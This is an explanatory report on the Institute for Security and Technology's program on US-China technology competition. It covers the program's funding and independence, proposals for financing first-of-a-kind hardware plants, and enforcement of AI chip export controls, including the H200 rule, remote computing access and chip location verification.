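# The Institute for Security and Technology's Geopolitics of Technology Program and US-China Competition

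## What the program is and how it describes competition with China

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) is a US nonprofit think tank that works on security problems created by new technologies. It was founded in 2017 and is based in the San Francisco Bay Area, with a second office in Washington. Its stated mission is to unite "technology and policy leaders to create actionable solutions to emerging security challenges". Its work covers ransomware, crisis communication between nuclear powers, the risks of advanced AI, and industrial and technological competition between the United States and China.

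Philip Reiner, a co-founder of IST, is its chief executive. According to his IST profile, he was senior director for South Asia on President Obama's National Security Council staff, and before that a civil servant in the Pentagon's policy office. Megan Stifel is chief operating officer.

Until September 2026, IST divided its work into three pillars, described in the preface to *Unlocking U.S. Technological Competitiveness* (Purser and Singh, 2024). Future of Digital Security deals with the risks of society's dependence on digital technology. Innovation and Catastrophic Risk deals with threats that technology might pose to society's existence. Geopolitics of Technology, which includes the work on China, tries to anticipate how disruptive technologies will affect security in three areas: the international balance of power, the domestic affairs of states, and relations between governments and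 industries.

A different structure has since replaced the pillars. On September 10, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) announced two centers, one focused on cybersecurity and the other, the Perry-Shultz Center for Technology & Strategic Stability, on the risk of conflict between states. The second is named after former cabinet secretaries William Perry and George Shultz. Its president is Steven M. Kelly, who served on the National Security Council and in the FBI. The center builds on IST's earlier China work and on contacts with Chinese counterparts about the risks of frontier AI. The program still has its own page and project list on IST's website.

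IST usually brings officials, investors and people from companies together in private, researches the problems they raise, and then publishes recommendations. For its main China project, it formed groups on biotechnology, energy and quantum technology. Each met three times, and IST published a paper after each round. The biotechnology group included entrepreneurs, technologists, investors and staff from Congress and the executive branch. *Strategic Balancing Initiative Hosts DC Event on Overcoming Misalignments* (2024) describes one of IST's public-facing events, held in Washington with US and foreign officials and John Negroponte, a former director of national intelligence. Across all its subjects, IST counts more than 70 working groups, roundtables and workshops in 2025, and 97 recommendations.

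Private meetings let people speak frankly about their own companies, but outside readers cannot check who said what or how many agreed. All three groups asked for more government capital, better access to government laboratories and clearer guidance on federal programs. Companies in these fields would benefit from all of these, so the requests are good evidence of what the companies find difficult but weaker evidence of which policy would help the country most.

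### The program's projects

IST's page *The Geopolitics of Technology* lists four current and six past projects. It gives a description and dates but no title for some of the past projects.

Current:

- AI Antitrust and National Security (under way by August 2025): how courts might design remedies against AI companies that lose antitrust cases.
- AI Chip Export Control Initiative (launched May 2025): enforcement of the rules that keep advanced AI chips from adversaries.
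- Energy FIRST: keeping US and allied energy supplies running through conflict and crisis.
- Religious Voices and Responsible AI: work with evangelical churches and mosques on the ethics and social effects of AI.

Past:

- The effects of AI techniques on international security and stability (2017–2019).
- The long-term opportunities and risks of AI for international security and warfare (2017–2019).
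- A joint initiative with the Center for a New American Security, another think tank (2020–2021).
- Support for Ukraine's media against disinformation (2021–2022).
- The effects of digital technology on human cognition, and what they mean for democracy (2022).
- Strategic Balancing Initiative (2022–2025): competition between the United States and China in technology and industry.

Only the Strategic Balancing Initiative is explicitly about China. IST's description of the chip project refers to "adversarial actors" without naming a country, although IST staff discuss the project mainly in terms of China. The program's introductory text focuses on disinformation, trust in democracy and the war in Ukraine, and cites Starlink's internet service there as an example of a company's technology affecting a conflict. It does not mention China. China is a large interest of the program, but most of the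 ten projects are about something else.

The program page dates the Strategic Balancing Initiative from 2022 to 2025, while IST's second paper under the title *Unlocking U.S. Technological Competitiveness* says the working groups began in 2023. IST still lists the initiative under *Current Projects*. Whether or not the initiative has formally ended, IST has continued to work on its subject, publishing a further report on financing hardware in October 2025 and holding an event on how China builds AI power in May 2026.

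### Funding and independence

Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, funded the chip project. IST's *IST Launching AI Chip Export Control Initiative with Support from Open Philanthropy* (2025) announced the grant, and Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists it at $240,597. The funder thus groups the project with work on risks from AI, whereas IST presents it as a matter of national security and competitiveness. A funder concerned mainly with dangerous AI and a think tank concerned with China can both want tighter control of chips for reasons that only partly overlap.

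The Strategic Balancing Initiative's funding is harder to trace. Purser and Singh thank their working groups but name no funder. The Institute for Security and Technology's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) shows revenue of $9.7 million and spending of $5.7 million for the whole organization. Non-government grants made up about 96 percent of the revenue. Foreign governments gave roughly $200,000, and the US government gave nothing. Supporters include foundations, the German and Swiss foreign ministries, anonymous donors, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The accounts do not divide revenue by project, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the China work any one donor supports.

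IST's *Intellectual Independence Policy* commits it to keeping control of sponsored work and refusing money from anyone who tries to sway its findings or advice. IST also promises not to lobby. These rules are sensible, and they matter because several donors have a commercial interest in the results. AWS and Microsoft buy many AI chips and rent out computing power, so chip controls and rules for cloud providers affect them directly.

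Two facts fit poorly with the policy. First, IST says that, as a nonpartisan body, it does not "adopt or advocate positions on particular matters", yet it issued those 97 recommendations in 2025 and sent the White House formal comments on a national AI plan under its own name. IST may mean to distinguish nonpartisan advice from campaigning, but the policy does not make that distinction. Second, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that works on technology competition with China, was both a donor to IST and a contributor to the design of one of its studies. It is listed among IST's supporters for 2025, and Khan (2025), in *The Missing Middle*, IST's report on hardware finance, thanks it for "helping shape this endeavor". Khan discloses this help, and it does not prove interference.

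The policy mostly covers donors and addresses authors' outside interests only through a general requirement of professional ethics. Michael Brown, who co-wrote IST's main report on venture capital, is a partner at the venture capital firm Shield Capital, as the report states.

### The case for competing with China

Brown said in an IST podcast, *Why Venture Capital is Indispensable for U.S. Industrial Strategy*, that China's aim "is to displace us as the technology and economic superpower". IST's page *Strategic Balancing Initiative* sets out most of the reasoning behind this conclusion.

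It begins with the economy. Technology is a large market and also an input to other industries such as energy, health care and finance, so a country that leads in technology grows richer throughout its economy. Its companies also benefit from being first, because early companies tend to set the technical standards that later companies and other countries must follow. The resulting wealth supports national security. Technology also adds to security directly, since armed forces use many of the same products as civilians.

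Brown and Singh (2024), in *Why Venture Capital Is Indispensable for U.S. Industrial Strategy*, use mobile networks as an example. The United States introduced fourth-generation (4G) service in 2008, with ten times the data rate of the previous generation. By their account, this contributed to 70 percent growth in wireless revenue between 2011 and 2014 and raised jobs by more than 80 percent. American firms then built the network equipment, devices and apps that others adopted, and each new user made the system more valuable to the rest. With 5G, the Chinese company Huawei tried to take the same position, helped by state subsidies of land and capital. Brown and Singh warn that Huawei's success would give China the economic gains, the means to spy on global communications, and a head start in military uses such as drone swarms.

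The example makes the mechanism clear, but it supports less than Brown and Singh claim. The figures show a boom after 4G arrived, but do not separate the benefit of leading from the benefit of having faster networks, which a country that bought 4G equipment from abroad also enjoyed. A comparison with such a country would help, but Brown and Singh do not make one. They also do not estimate what Huawei's early lead has cost the United States.

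Their comparison of the two countries has a similar weakness, because it uses no common measure of leadership. They list sixteen technologies in which China leads, including batteries, solar panels, small drones and hypersonic weapons, and seven in which it challenges an American lead, including AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. The list, which comes from briefings they prepared for officials between 2017 and 2022, puts the number of people who shop online beside achievements in quantum communication. It is useful as a survey of their concerns, but it doesn't show how far ahead either country is.

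Brown and Singh argue that if China dominates the critical technologies, it will capture trillions of dollars in output, and the United States and its allies will depend on it for essential goods. They say the American economy could end up concentrated in finance, agriculture and low-skill services, with a military that is less advanced and harder to afford. They attach no probabilities to these outcomes, so the scenario is best read as a worst case.

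The last step in the argument, and the basis for IST's recommendations, is that American companies and investors respond to customers and returns, which do not necessarily favor the technologies the government wants built. Brown and Singh estimate that as much as 90 percent of venture capital goes into software, which is cheaper to develop and pays back sooner, while many of the technologies on official security lists need factories and expensive equipment. Washington also has less influence over research than it once had. Federal spending on research and development fell from nearly 2 percent of GDP in 1964 to 0.66 percent in 2021. Business spending made up the difference and kept the national total near 3 percent, so the main change was that businesses chose more of the projects.

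Companies have another reason to see China differently from officials, because they do business there. Purser and Singh found that everyone in their discussions described the relationship as contested at best, but some stressed how much US firms rely on Chinese goods, production steps that are rare or costly elsewhere, and workers who studied in China. One company said that 15 percent of its staff came from China. Craig Allen, then president of the US-China Business Council, said at an IST event that it was a fallacy to attribute Chinese success to "copying and espionage only". He pointed to heavy investment and a technical workforce that is, by some measures, eight times the size of America's.

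Khan takes a different tone, quoting former attorney general William Barr on an "economic blitzkrieg" and former FBI director Christopher Wray on theft of intellectual property at historic scale, both from speeches in 2020. Most of her report is about how the two countries finance hardware companies, so her case does not rest on theft alone. But the speeches are statements by officials and include no estimate of how much of China's progress came from theft. That share matters for policy, because guarding American technology would slow China considerably if copying explains most of its progress. If Allen is right about investment and skills, the United States would gain less from guarding its technology and would have to get better at building things.

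### Building capacity and restricting access

The argument leads to two kinds of policy, and IST works on both. The Strategic Balancing Initiative and the finance reports that came out of it are meant to strengthen the United States by making it easier to turn research into products and factories. The chip project is meant to limit what China can obtain. Efforts to build American capacity succeed if plants open and sell their output, while restrictions can succeed without any new American plants, as long as China makes slower progress than it otherwise would.

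Restriction depends on the idea of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. IST's *AI Chip Export Control Initiative* applies the term to the processors that train advanced AI systems, because the same chip can run a commercial chatbot or support a weapons program. Brown and Singh count every technology on their critical list as dual-use, including energy and biotechnology. No government could stop trade in all of them, so officials must still decide which products to control.

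Export controls put such decisions into effect by forbidding the sale of certain goods or technology abroad, or by requiring the seller to get a government license first. The restrictions can depend on the product's technical performance, the destination country, the buyer, and the intended use.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces controls on dual-use exports. It decides license applications together with other departments and keeps a list of foreign companies and organizations that exporters may not supply without a license. The State Department controls most exports of weapons and other purely military goods.

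The two kinds of policy can interfere with each other. Chip companies fund research partly from foreign sales, so an export ban that hurts China may also leave an American firm with less money to develop its next product. Participants at IST's 2024 Washington event saw a related problem inside the government, where some agencies consider it risky to approve an export and others consider it risky to block a deal. The agencies operate under different laws, which limits how far they can agree.

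In August 2025 the US government let Nvidia and AMD keep selling certain AI chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Jennifer Tang, who works on the chip project, said in *Q&A* (Ilsley-Greene, 2025) that this replaced strict denial with a managed flow of chips, and that treating controls as negotiable could weaken their credibility with allies and rivals. In the same interview, Khan proposed that the government share the risk of investing in domestic hardware. She also supported a Treasury rule that limits American investment in sensitive Chinese industries, partly because it would keep more capital in the United States.

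## Financing hardware and securing supply chains

IST developed its proposals for building American capacity in three stages. In the first half of 2024, its working groups on biotechnology, energy and quantum technology described what holds their industries back. Brown and Singh then examined why venture capital, money that specialist funds invest in young companies in exchange for shares, rarely goes to hardware. A year later, Khan narrowed the problem to the cost of a company's first factory.

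### What the working groups proposed

Members of the biotechnology group said they lacked data. Medical, toxicity and drug data are stored in incompatible computer systems, strict rules govern their use, and companies hesitate to share what they own. Purser and Singh proposed in February 2024 that the federal government set up shared data repositories. Under the version they developed in March, companies could upload privately funded research and others could pay to use it. This would reduce duplicated work, but much of the useful data belongs to competitors. One question Purser and Singh leave open is how to set payments high enough to attract contributors without putting off users.

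Members of the energy group feared that a new Congress would cut the clean-energy tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. Purser and Singh first suggested pooling data on experimental technology so that insurers could price its risks. By March, they had turned to demand mandates, such as a law requiring a minimum share of sustainable aviation fuel by a set date. They cite the Renewable Fuel Standard, which increased American use of ethanol, as a precedent. A mandate gives a new plant customers at little cost to the government, although airlines and their passengers would pay more. It may not remove the political risk, though, because Congress could repeal it too. Some participants wanted to tie the new rules to benefits for farmers, which might make repeal harder.

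The June paper also supports requirements for nuclear power at new data centers. Purser and Singh disclose in the paper that Purser has a close relative who works for a nuclear power company.

The difficulty in quantum technology was a lack of shared terms. Federal laws, executive orders and state programs define the field differently, and experts disagree about which uses are near-term. Existing support is also hard to find. One participant praised a foreign program and wished the United States had an equivalent, then learned from another participant that the foreign program was copied from an American one. Purser and Singh recommend that the Commerce Department map the sector and its terms. This would cost little and help officials direct their spending, but it would not fund equipment.

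All three groups also wanted a public capital framework, a guide to which kind of government money suits each stage of a company's growth, and Brown and Singh wrote one.

### Why venture capital favors software

Venture funds earn most of their profit from a few investments. Brown and Singh describe a $100 million fund that puts $10 million into each of ten companies. If nine fail and the tenth returns $400 million, the fund still ranks among the top 5 percent in the industry. Investors cannot know which company will succeed, so they look for a possible return of 20 to 40 times their money from each one.

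Software costs less to develop and pays back sooner, which makes such returns more likely. Software companies can rent computing power, reuse free code and quickly test a product with customers. Brown and Singh conclude that no tax break for venture funds would be large enough to change this, though lower taxes on hardware companies themselves could help.

Investors judge a proposal by its team, market and technology. The founders need business experience as well as scientific skill. The market must be large enough to support a company worth at least $1 billion, even with competitors. The technology must be past basic research, so that customers can try a product within a few years.

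The five recommendations in the report largely follow from these tests:

- Rank federally funded research by national importance and commercial promise. The White House science office could do the ranking, and the National Science Foundation could run the resulting program.
- Help scientists form companies with experienced managers, and pay the teams for a limited time while they look for investors.
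- Make clear how much the government expects to buy, and award contracts early.
- Pay for demonstrations that a technology works. The battery company Anthro Energy had no venture investors when it received a small federal grant in 2022, and it raised its first large round in early 2024.
- Match public money to the product. The government would take shares in technologies that cost $1 billion or more to develop, guarantee loans for pilot production, and use contracts at every level of cost.

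Brown and Singh consider contracts the most powerful of these tools. SpaceX had raised about $224 million and was close to bankruptcy when NASA awarded it a $1.6 billion cargo contract in 2008. It has since raised nearly $9.5 billion. They also cite the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. The office found that venture investors put in $10 to $20 for every dollar of its prototype contracts.

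Neither example shows how much of the investment the contracts caused. SpaceX is an exceptional success, and the Defense Innovation Unit selects promising companies, some of which would have found investors anyway. The ratio comes from the unit's own annual report, and Brown used to direct the unit. Contracts also work better where the government is a major customer, as it is for satellites, than in a consumer market such as car batteries.

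### The missing middle

Khan studies deep tech companies, which are built on new science or engineering and usually make hardware that takes years and much capital to develop. In her account, such a company can raise about $20 million to prove that its science works, and it can finance expansion once it has a running factory. Between those stages, it struggles to raise the $50 million to $300 million it needs for a first-of-a-kind facility, the first plant to make a new technology at commercial scale. Khan calls this funding gap the missing middle.

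A standard venture fund lasts ten years. Its managers invest during the first four and try to sell their holdings between years seven and ten. Khan estimates that hardware companies need ten to fifteen years to get from a proven technology to commercial manufacturing. Some investors have adapted. Breakthrough Energy Ventures, which has raised over $3 billion, uses twenty-year funds. But even with a longer term, a $500 million fund would have to put 30 percent of its money into a $150 million plant, leaving too little to spread the risk across other companies. Venture investors also know more about judging prototypes than about construction budgets, suppliers and factory yields.

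Private equity firms and banks routinely finance projects of this size, but they want an operating record and customers under contract. Data centers meet those conditions and attracted $50 billion in 2024. Federal programs leave a similar gap. Early research grants usually end at $2 million to $10 million, while four large chipmakers received about 69 percent of the $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law to expand American chip production. Companies receive tax credits for making batteries and solar parts only after a plant is running.

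Khan's main example is QuantumScape, a California company founded in 2010 to develop solid-state batteries. It spent ten years on research before showing working prototypes in late 2020. That November it merged with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), a listed shell company that raises money to buy a private business. The deal raised about $1 billion for pilot production. Investor enthusiasm for SPACs soon faded, so later companies could not rely on them for funding.

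The QuantumScape case clearly shows why a ten-year fund is too short, but it is weaker evidence that financing was the main obstacle. Khan said in an IST interview that the company's problem was its financing, not its technology. Yet by her own account, it obtained the money in 2020 and still had no revenue in 2024.

Khan's broader evidence comes from interviews and funding data. Between April and September 2025, IST interviewed ten venture firms with funds of more than $500 million that had backed companies trying to build a first plant. Khan also used the Crunchbase database to collect funding rounds of at least $1 million between 2020 and 2024 in semiconductors, batteries, quantum computing, advanced manufacturing and robotics. Investors call successive rounds seed, Series A and Series B, and Khan groups all later rounds as growth.

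| Stage | Deals | Total raised | Average deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | 58 | $150.4 million | $2.6 million |
| Seed | 357 | $2.04 billion | $5.7 million |
| Series A | 294 | $8.48 billion | $28.8 million |
| Series B | 205 | $10.63 billion | $51.9 million |
| Growth | 184 | $68.14 billion | $370.3 million |
| Total | 1,098 | $89.45 billion | $81.5 million |

The number of deals falls by 30 percent between Series A and Series B, more than at any other step after seed funding. Khan takes this as evidence of the missing middle. But some companies fail or are acquired at every stage, so the number would fall even if finance were plentiful. Khan does not provide a comparison with software companies, which would show whether a 30 percent drop is unusual.

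The table also counts deals, although Khan describes its 1,098 entries as companies. One company can appear several times, so her statement that 28 percent of early-stage companies reached growth funding does not follow from these figures. Her two sources also place the capital shortage at different stages. Her interview summary puts first plants at the growth stage and rates capital there as scarce, but growth deals account for 76 percent of the money in the database. The interviews are still good evidence that venture firms avoid paying for first plants, though the deal counts add little support.

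### China's factories and state funds

Chinese companies make 76 percent of the world's lithium-ion batteries and over 80 percent of its solar panels. Khan attributes much of this to policy banks, state lenders that support government priorities. She says they approve loans in three months and lend for fifteen years at 1.2 percent interest, whereas American companies that can borrow at all pay 4 to 6 percent over five to seven years.

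Her sources for the Chinese terms are databases of China's lending abroad, which provide little evidence of what a battery maker inside China pays. She has better evidence on chips. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, studied 21 semiconductor companies and found that four Chinese ones received $4.85 billion in below-market loans between 2014 and 2018, or 98 percent of all such lending in the group.

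Besides cheap loans, CATL, the Chinese company that leads the world battery market, benefited from $47 billion in electric-vehicle subsidies between 2009 and 2022 and from an official list that shut out foreign battery suppliers between 2015 and 2019. Copying the loans alone might therefore not reproduce CATL's success. Khan says that trade commitments prevent the United States from protecting new manufacturers as China did. Those commitments have not ruled out all protection, though. Purser and Singh reported in June 2024 that the White House had announced new tariffs on Chinese batteries, solar cells and electric vehicles.

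China's government guidance funds, state pools meant to invest in favored industries, have done much less well. Officials created 2,107 of them and hoped to raise $1.86 trillion. They raised $940 billion, and 66 percent of the funds had made no investments. Khan blames officials' incentives. Evaluations give half their weight to preserving state assets, so an official risks more by backing a failure than by leaving money unspent. Some funds must also invest locally, whether or not there are suitable companies. A fund in Guizhou province set a target of 100 billion to 150 billion yuan ($14 billion to $22 billion) for data businesses and had invested in none by 2021.

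The city of Hefei shows that public investors can do better. In 2020 it led a 7 billion yuan investment in the struggling carmaker NIO's Chinese business, with the right to sell the shares back if the business missed its targets. Within two years the city had made about 5.5 times its money. Khan doubts many other cities could repeat this.

Several of her figures need correcting. The 66 percent is a share of funds, not of money, so it does not support her later statement that only a third of the $940 billion is in use. She dates the count to 2022, but it comes from a study published in March 2021. Her summary says that a corruption investigation froze a $47.5 billion chip fund for five months in 2022. As her introduction and later chapters show, that sum is the fund's third phase, which began in May 2024, and the money that sat idle in 2022 was the $29 billion second phase. She also repeats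 the Guizhou target in dollars instead of yuan, which makes it about seven times too large. Most of these mistakes make the funds' poor performance look worse than it was.

### Khan's four proposals

Khan wants the US government to offer long-term capital without choosing the companies itself. Private investors would find the projects, and public programs would make them easier to finance.

| Proposal | Public commitment | Private money expected per public dollar | Implied private capital |
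|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantees for fifteen-year loans to first plants | $50–100 billion | $5–10 | $250 billion–$1 trillion |
| Advance commitments to buy products | $20–30 billion | $10–20 | $200–600 billion |
| Grants of $10–50 million to demonstrate technology | $0.5–1 billion a year | About $10 | $5–10 billion a year |
| Six-month approval deadlines and protection from later withdrawal | None stated | None stated | None stated |

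The guarantees and purchases alone imply between $450 billion and $1.6 trillion of private investment. That is five to eighteen times what all the deals in Khan's five-year sample raised. The upper figure is larger than the $1.3 trillion of private infrastructure assets she hopes to draw on.

The ratio for loan guarantees is particularly doubtful. When the government guarantees a loan, it promises to repay the lender if the borrower cannot. A program that guarantees $50 billion of debt therefore supports about $50 billion of lending, plus whatever the owners invest, unless each guarantee covers only a small part of its loan. A ratio of five or ten would be more plausible if Khan counted only the money set aside for expected losses, but she does not define it that way. She bases the ratio on past Energy Department loans but shows no calculation.

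She also expects interest rates below 3 percent. A guarantee protects lenders against default, but lenders have no reason to accept a lower rate than the US government pays on its own debt, which was about 4 percent for ten-year bonds when she wrote. Rates below that would require a further subsidy, and her plan does not include its cost.

The case for purchase commitments relies on the Defense Innovation Unit's ratio, which measures venture investment that followed small prototype contracts. That ratio may not hold for factory loans tied to multibillion-dollar orders. Even so, this proposal has the clearest logic, because a signed order gives banks the evidence of future income that they say a first plant lacks.

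Khan presents her work as a continuation of Brown and Singh's, but the two reports disagree about when loans are necessary. Brown and Singh say hardware costing less than $500 million to develop needs no direct government incentives, even for pilot production, as long as the government awards contracts. Khan's entire range of $50 million to $300 million falls below that limit. Guarantees may still make sense for products the government buys in small quantities, but neither report draws that distinction.

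### Interests, criticism and adoption

The investors IST interviewed could gain from these programs. If a company can borrow cheaply for its factory, its shareholders don't have to put in as much money or give up as much ownership. Brown and Singh also suggest forgiving government-backed loans when a business fails. Taxpayers would bear the loss, while investors would keep most of the profit from a success. Brown is a partner in a venture firm, so he belongs to the group that would benefit.

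As with the working groups, these interests make it important to hear from others, though they do not make the diagnosis wrong. Khan's ten firms include no banks, although banks' reluctance is central to her case. Her report also presents as interview evidence a software investor's remark that government orders would make hardware equally attractive, but the remark had appeared in nearly the same words in Brown and Singh's report a year earlier.

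Critics of industrial policy often cite Solyndra, a solar company that went bankrupt in 2011 after receiving a federal loan guarantee, to argue that officials are poor at choosing companies and that the public pays for their mistakes. Khan replies that the Energy Department loans of that period, which also included $465 million for Tesla, made money overall and lost only about 5 percent to failures. This answers the claim that public lending must lose money, but it does not show that the successful borrowers needed government help or that a program limited to first plants would have equally low losses.

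Brown and Singh cite an August 2024 *Financial Times* count that found delays at 40 percent of the major manufacturing projects connected to the new industrial subsidy laws. The projects' difficulties included falling electric-car sales and cheap Chinese imports. Brown and Singh propose creating demand through government orders, but that would help least where most customers are private.

By October 2025, the US government had adopted parts of this agenda, but none of Khan's four proposals in full. It had taken shares in the mining companies MP Materials, Lithium Americas and Trilogy Metals, and had converted a $10 billion grant to Intel into a 9.9 percent stake. Brown and Singh favor public shareholding for costly early-stage technologies, not for mines or an established chipmaker.

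The closest match to the loan proposal was the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital, which could lend up to $984 million in total through loans of $10 million to $150 million. Khan says these loans are too small for first plants, but they cover a good part of the range she proposes. The larger difference is the budget, which is at most 2 percent of what she recommends. Policy had also become less reliable. Investors told her that the Energy Department had withdrawn loan commitments and tried to recover grants that companies had already spent.

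### Energy supply chains

New factories would not end American dependence on China if their materials still came from there. Chinese companies hold 90 percent of the world's capacity to make cathodes and 97 percent of its capacity to make anodes, the two electrodes in a battery. An American battery plant could therefore have to stop production if China cut off exports.

IST's working groups had already encountered this problem. Energy companies found it hard to leave Chinese suppliers because some Chinese equipment for turning plant matter into fuel was better than the alternatives. After the pandemic, biotechnology investors began to insist on backup suppliers or a complete break with China. Companies found replacements in Germany, India and the United States, which made their supply chains more resilient but more expensive.

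Energy FIRST, the program's project on keeping energy supplies running in a crisis, needs a different measure of success from Khan's. She measures how much private capital each public dollar attracts. A cheap plant with a single foreign supplier could do well by that measure and still be of little use in an emergency. Spare stocks and second suppliers would help in an emergency, but they cost money that investors may never recover.

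## Export controls on AI chips and remote computing

Chinese AI companies still depend on Nvidia's processors, and since 2022 the United States has required a license to sell them the most powerful ones. IST's AI Chip Export Control Initiative studies how buyers get around such restrictions. It aims to find out why compliance fails and to design an enforcement program that several US agencies could run with foreign partners.

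*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a six-page memo from February 2026, sets out the views of the initiative's working group. It covers two events from January 2026: a rule that let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, and a House vote to bring rented computing power under export controls. The memo does not name the group's members and attributes most opinions to "some" or "several" of them, so readers cannot tell how far the group agreed.

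### The H200 rule

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). BIS turned the announcement into a rule on January 13, 2026. It now reviews each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal, as it did before. The rule also covers AMD's MI325X and similar chips.

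An applicant must certify that:

- the sale will not materially delay orders from US customers;
- production for China will not take factory capacity away from US users;
- total shipments to China will not exceed 50 percent of equivalent shipments to users in the United States.

Under the 50 percent cap, a company that had shipped a million chips to American users could ship 500,000 to China. This protects American customers' priority in buying chips, but China's allowance grows with American sales, so the cap sets no fixed limit on Chinese computing power.

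The seller must also identify and document who will use the chips, restrict resale, and prevent outsiders from using them remotely without authorization.

BIS requires each H200 bound for China to pass through a US testing laboratory so that the government can collect a 25 percent tariff when the chip enters the United States. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H200, so a chip sent straight from Taiwan to China would never enter the United States, and no US import tariff would apply.

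Testing a chip in the United States does not show who will use it in China. Tang and Tran point out that buyers can move chips after import or hide behind shell companies. China also encourages civilian companies and the armed forces to share technology, which makes it hard to tell commercial buyers from military ones. Nvidia has said that the Chinese military has not bought its chips, but outsiders would have trouble confirming that for the same reasons.

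### Whether sales make China dependent

The H200 is no longer Nvidia's best product, and US data centers are already retiring it. But the memo cites an estimate that it is six times as powerful as the H20, the best chip Chinese companies could legally buy before. The H200 also has better software than Huawei's Ascend chips, works better in large clusters and does more computing per watt, although well-tuned Chinese systems narrow the gap. By another estimate in the memo, the rule would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s. That is more than twice the number of comparable chips Chinese factories were likely to make in 2026.

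Tang and Tran expect Beijing to prevent the lasting dependence on American chips that supporters of selling them to Chinese companies predict. They cite reports that officials approve imports selectively, in some cases only if the company also buys domestic chips under a "70:30" ratio, though they do not specify which share is domestic. Officials have also reportedly told companies to avoid foreign chips unless strictly necessary. Tang and Tran conclude that the H200 will help China train advanced models while its own factories catch up, but will not create lasting dependence. The licensing conditions may speed up the shift to Chinese hardware, since customer checks by an American supplier give Beijing a counterintelligence reason to prefer it.

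These two conclusions are in tension, because the sales add a great deal to China's computing power only if Beijing lets the chips in. If Beijing keeps most of them out to protect its own chipmakers, it gives up most of the short-term benefit.

So far, Beijing has kept out most of the H200 chips that Washington has licensed for sale to China. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that Washington granted licenses in May and that Nvidia said they had attracted little interest. H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in the second quarter. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter that ended on October 25. Washington had approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance,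 and several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each. Around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

Even if each of the ten approved buyers had received 10,000 chips, the total would be 100,000, about a tenth of the number in the memo. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all 600,000 stored chips, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of an H200's usual price, so that quarter's sales cannot account for most of them.

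On November 17, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

The sales figures support Tang and Tran's view that Beijing can decide how much effect American licenses have. They also suggest that the rule has helped China much less in the short term than the headline estimate, which was the maximum the rule allowed. The memo came out a few weeks after the rule, too early for good evidence either way on long-term dependence.

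### Renting instead of buying

A company can train a model on chips it doesn't own by renting time on a large cluster over a network. Export controls on shipments do not cover this arrangement. For example, engineers in Shanghai can remotely use chips that were lawfully shipped to a data center in Malaysia.

Tang and Tran call remote access a path of least resistance for companies that cannot buy chips directly. They cite reports that customers linked to China have hidden their identities by using intermediaries in countries with looser rules. But rented computing is easier to control than hardware in one respect, because the provider already measures each customer's use and can cut off access, while an exporter cannot take back a chip after shipping it.

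The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would give the Commerce Department clear authority over remote rentals of AI chips. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Commerce would have to write regulations before any restrictions took effect, and inform Congress of the risk they address and their likely effect on the economy.

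The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* lists the bill's move to the Senate Banking Committee as the latest step. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced their own version in December 2025, so the delay is not simply due to a party split.

Closing one channel can send demand to another. Tang and Tran describe three cases:

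- If China can import plenty of H200s, its companies may rent less, since owning hardware can be cheaper and a foreign provider cannot withdraw it.
- If renting becomes harder while older chips remain available, companies may buy more hardware, including on the black market.
- If countries define remote access differently, customers may move to non-American providers or to American providers' data centers abroad.

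The working group discussed a "tiered cloud," in which Nvidia's newest chips, the Blackwell generation, would come with stricter customer checks and limits on location, while older chips and routine work would remain widely available. Members thought this "quite doable" for overseas data centers, because the US government can attach conditions to chip exports. They saw more legal difficulty with data centers inside the United States, where foreign customers use chips that have not been exported.

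### The cost of monitoring thresholds

Most proposals for controlling rented computing would require providers to examine only jobs above a size threshold. The working group was concerned that a customer could divide one large job among several clusters.

Suppose officials want to know about any job that uses 10,000 chips. If a customer can split the job evenly across ten clusters, each cluster uses only 1,000 chips for it, and none reaches a 10,000-chip threshold. To be sure of detecting the job, officials would have to start monitoring at 1,000 chips.

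Everyone whose work falls between those two figures would now face identity checks and extra record-keeping, including a startup or university consortium that rents 1,500 chips for its own research. Providers also could not tell from size alone whether ten customers were working together, so they would have to compare accounts using information such as payment details and times of use. Tang and Tran say the government would need to decide what providers may collect, how long they may keep it, who may see it and what they may use it for.

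Some members of the group thought the burden would be small because typical research and commercial jobs use orders of magnitude less computing power than training a leading model. If an ordinary job is a hundred times smaller, it stays below the threshold even when the threshold is cut tenfold. This argument is reasonable for most customers, but the memo does not include the number of customers who run jobs between those two sizes, and the overall loss of privacy depends on that number.

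### What location verification can do

Once a chip has left the country, officials usually rely on paperwork to know where it is. Location verification would let the chip itself provide evidence of its location. A common method is to time its replies to servers at known places, since a signal needs a minimum time to cover a given distance. Tang and Tran report that early versions are accurate to within a few hundred miles.

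Location checks on chips can tell one region from another. Beijing is more than 2,500 miles from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip licensed for Malaysia but running in Beijing would stand out. Near a border, the check could be inconclusive. Hanoi is roughly 100 miles from China, so a chip there might appear to be across the border. Officials would have to choose between investigating many lawful owners and missing some smuggled chips.

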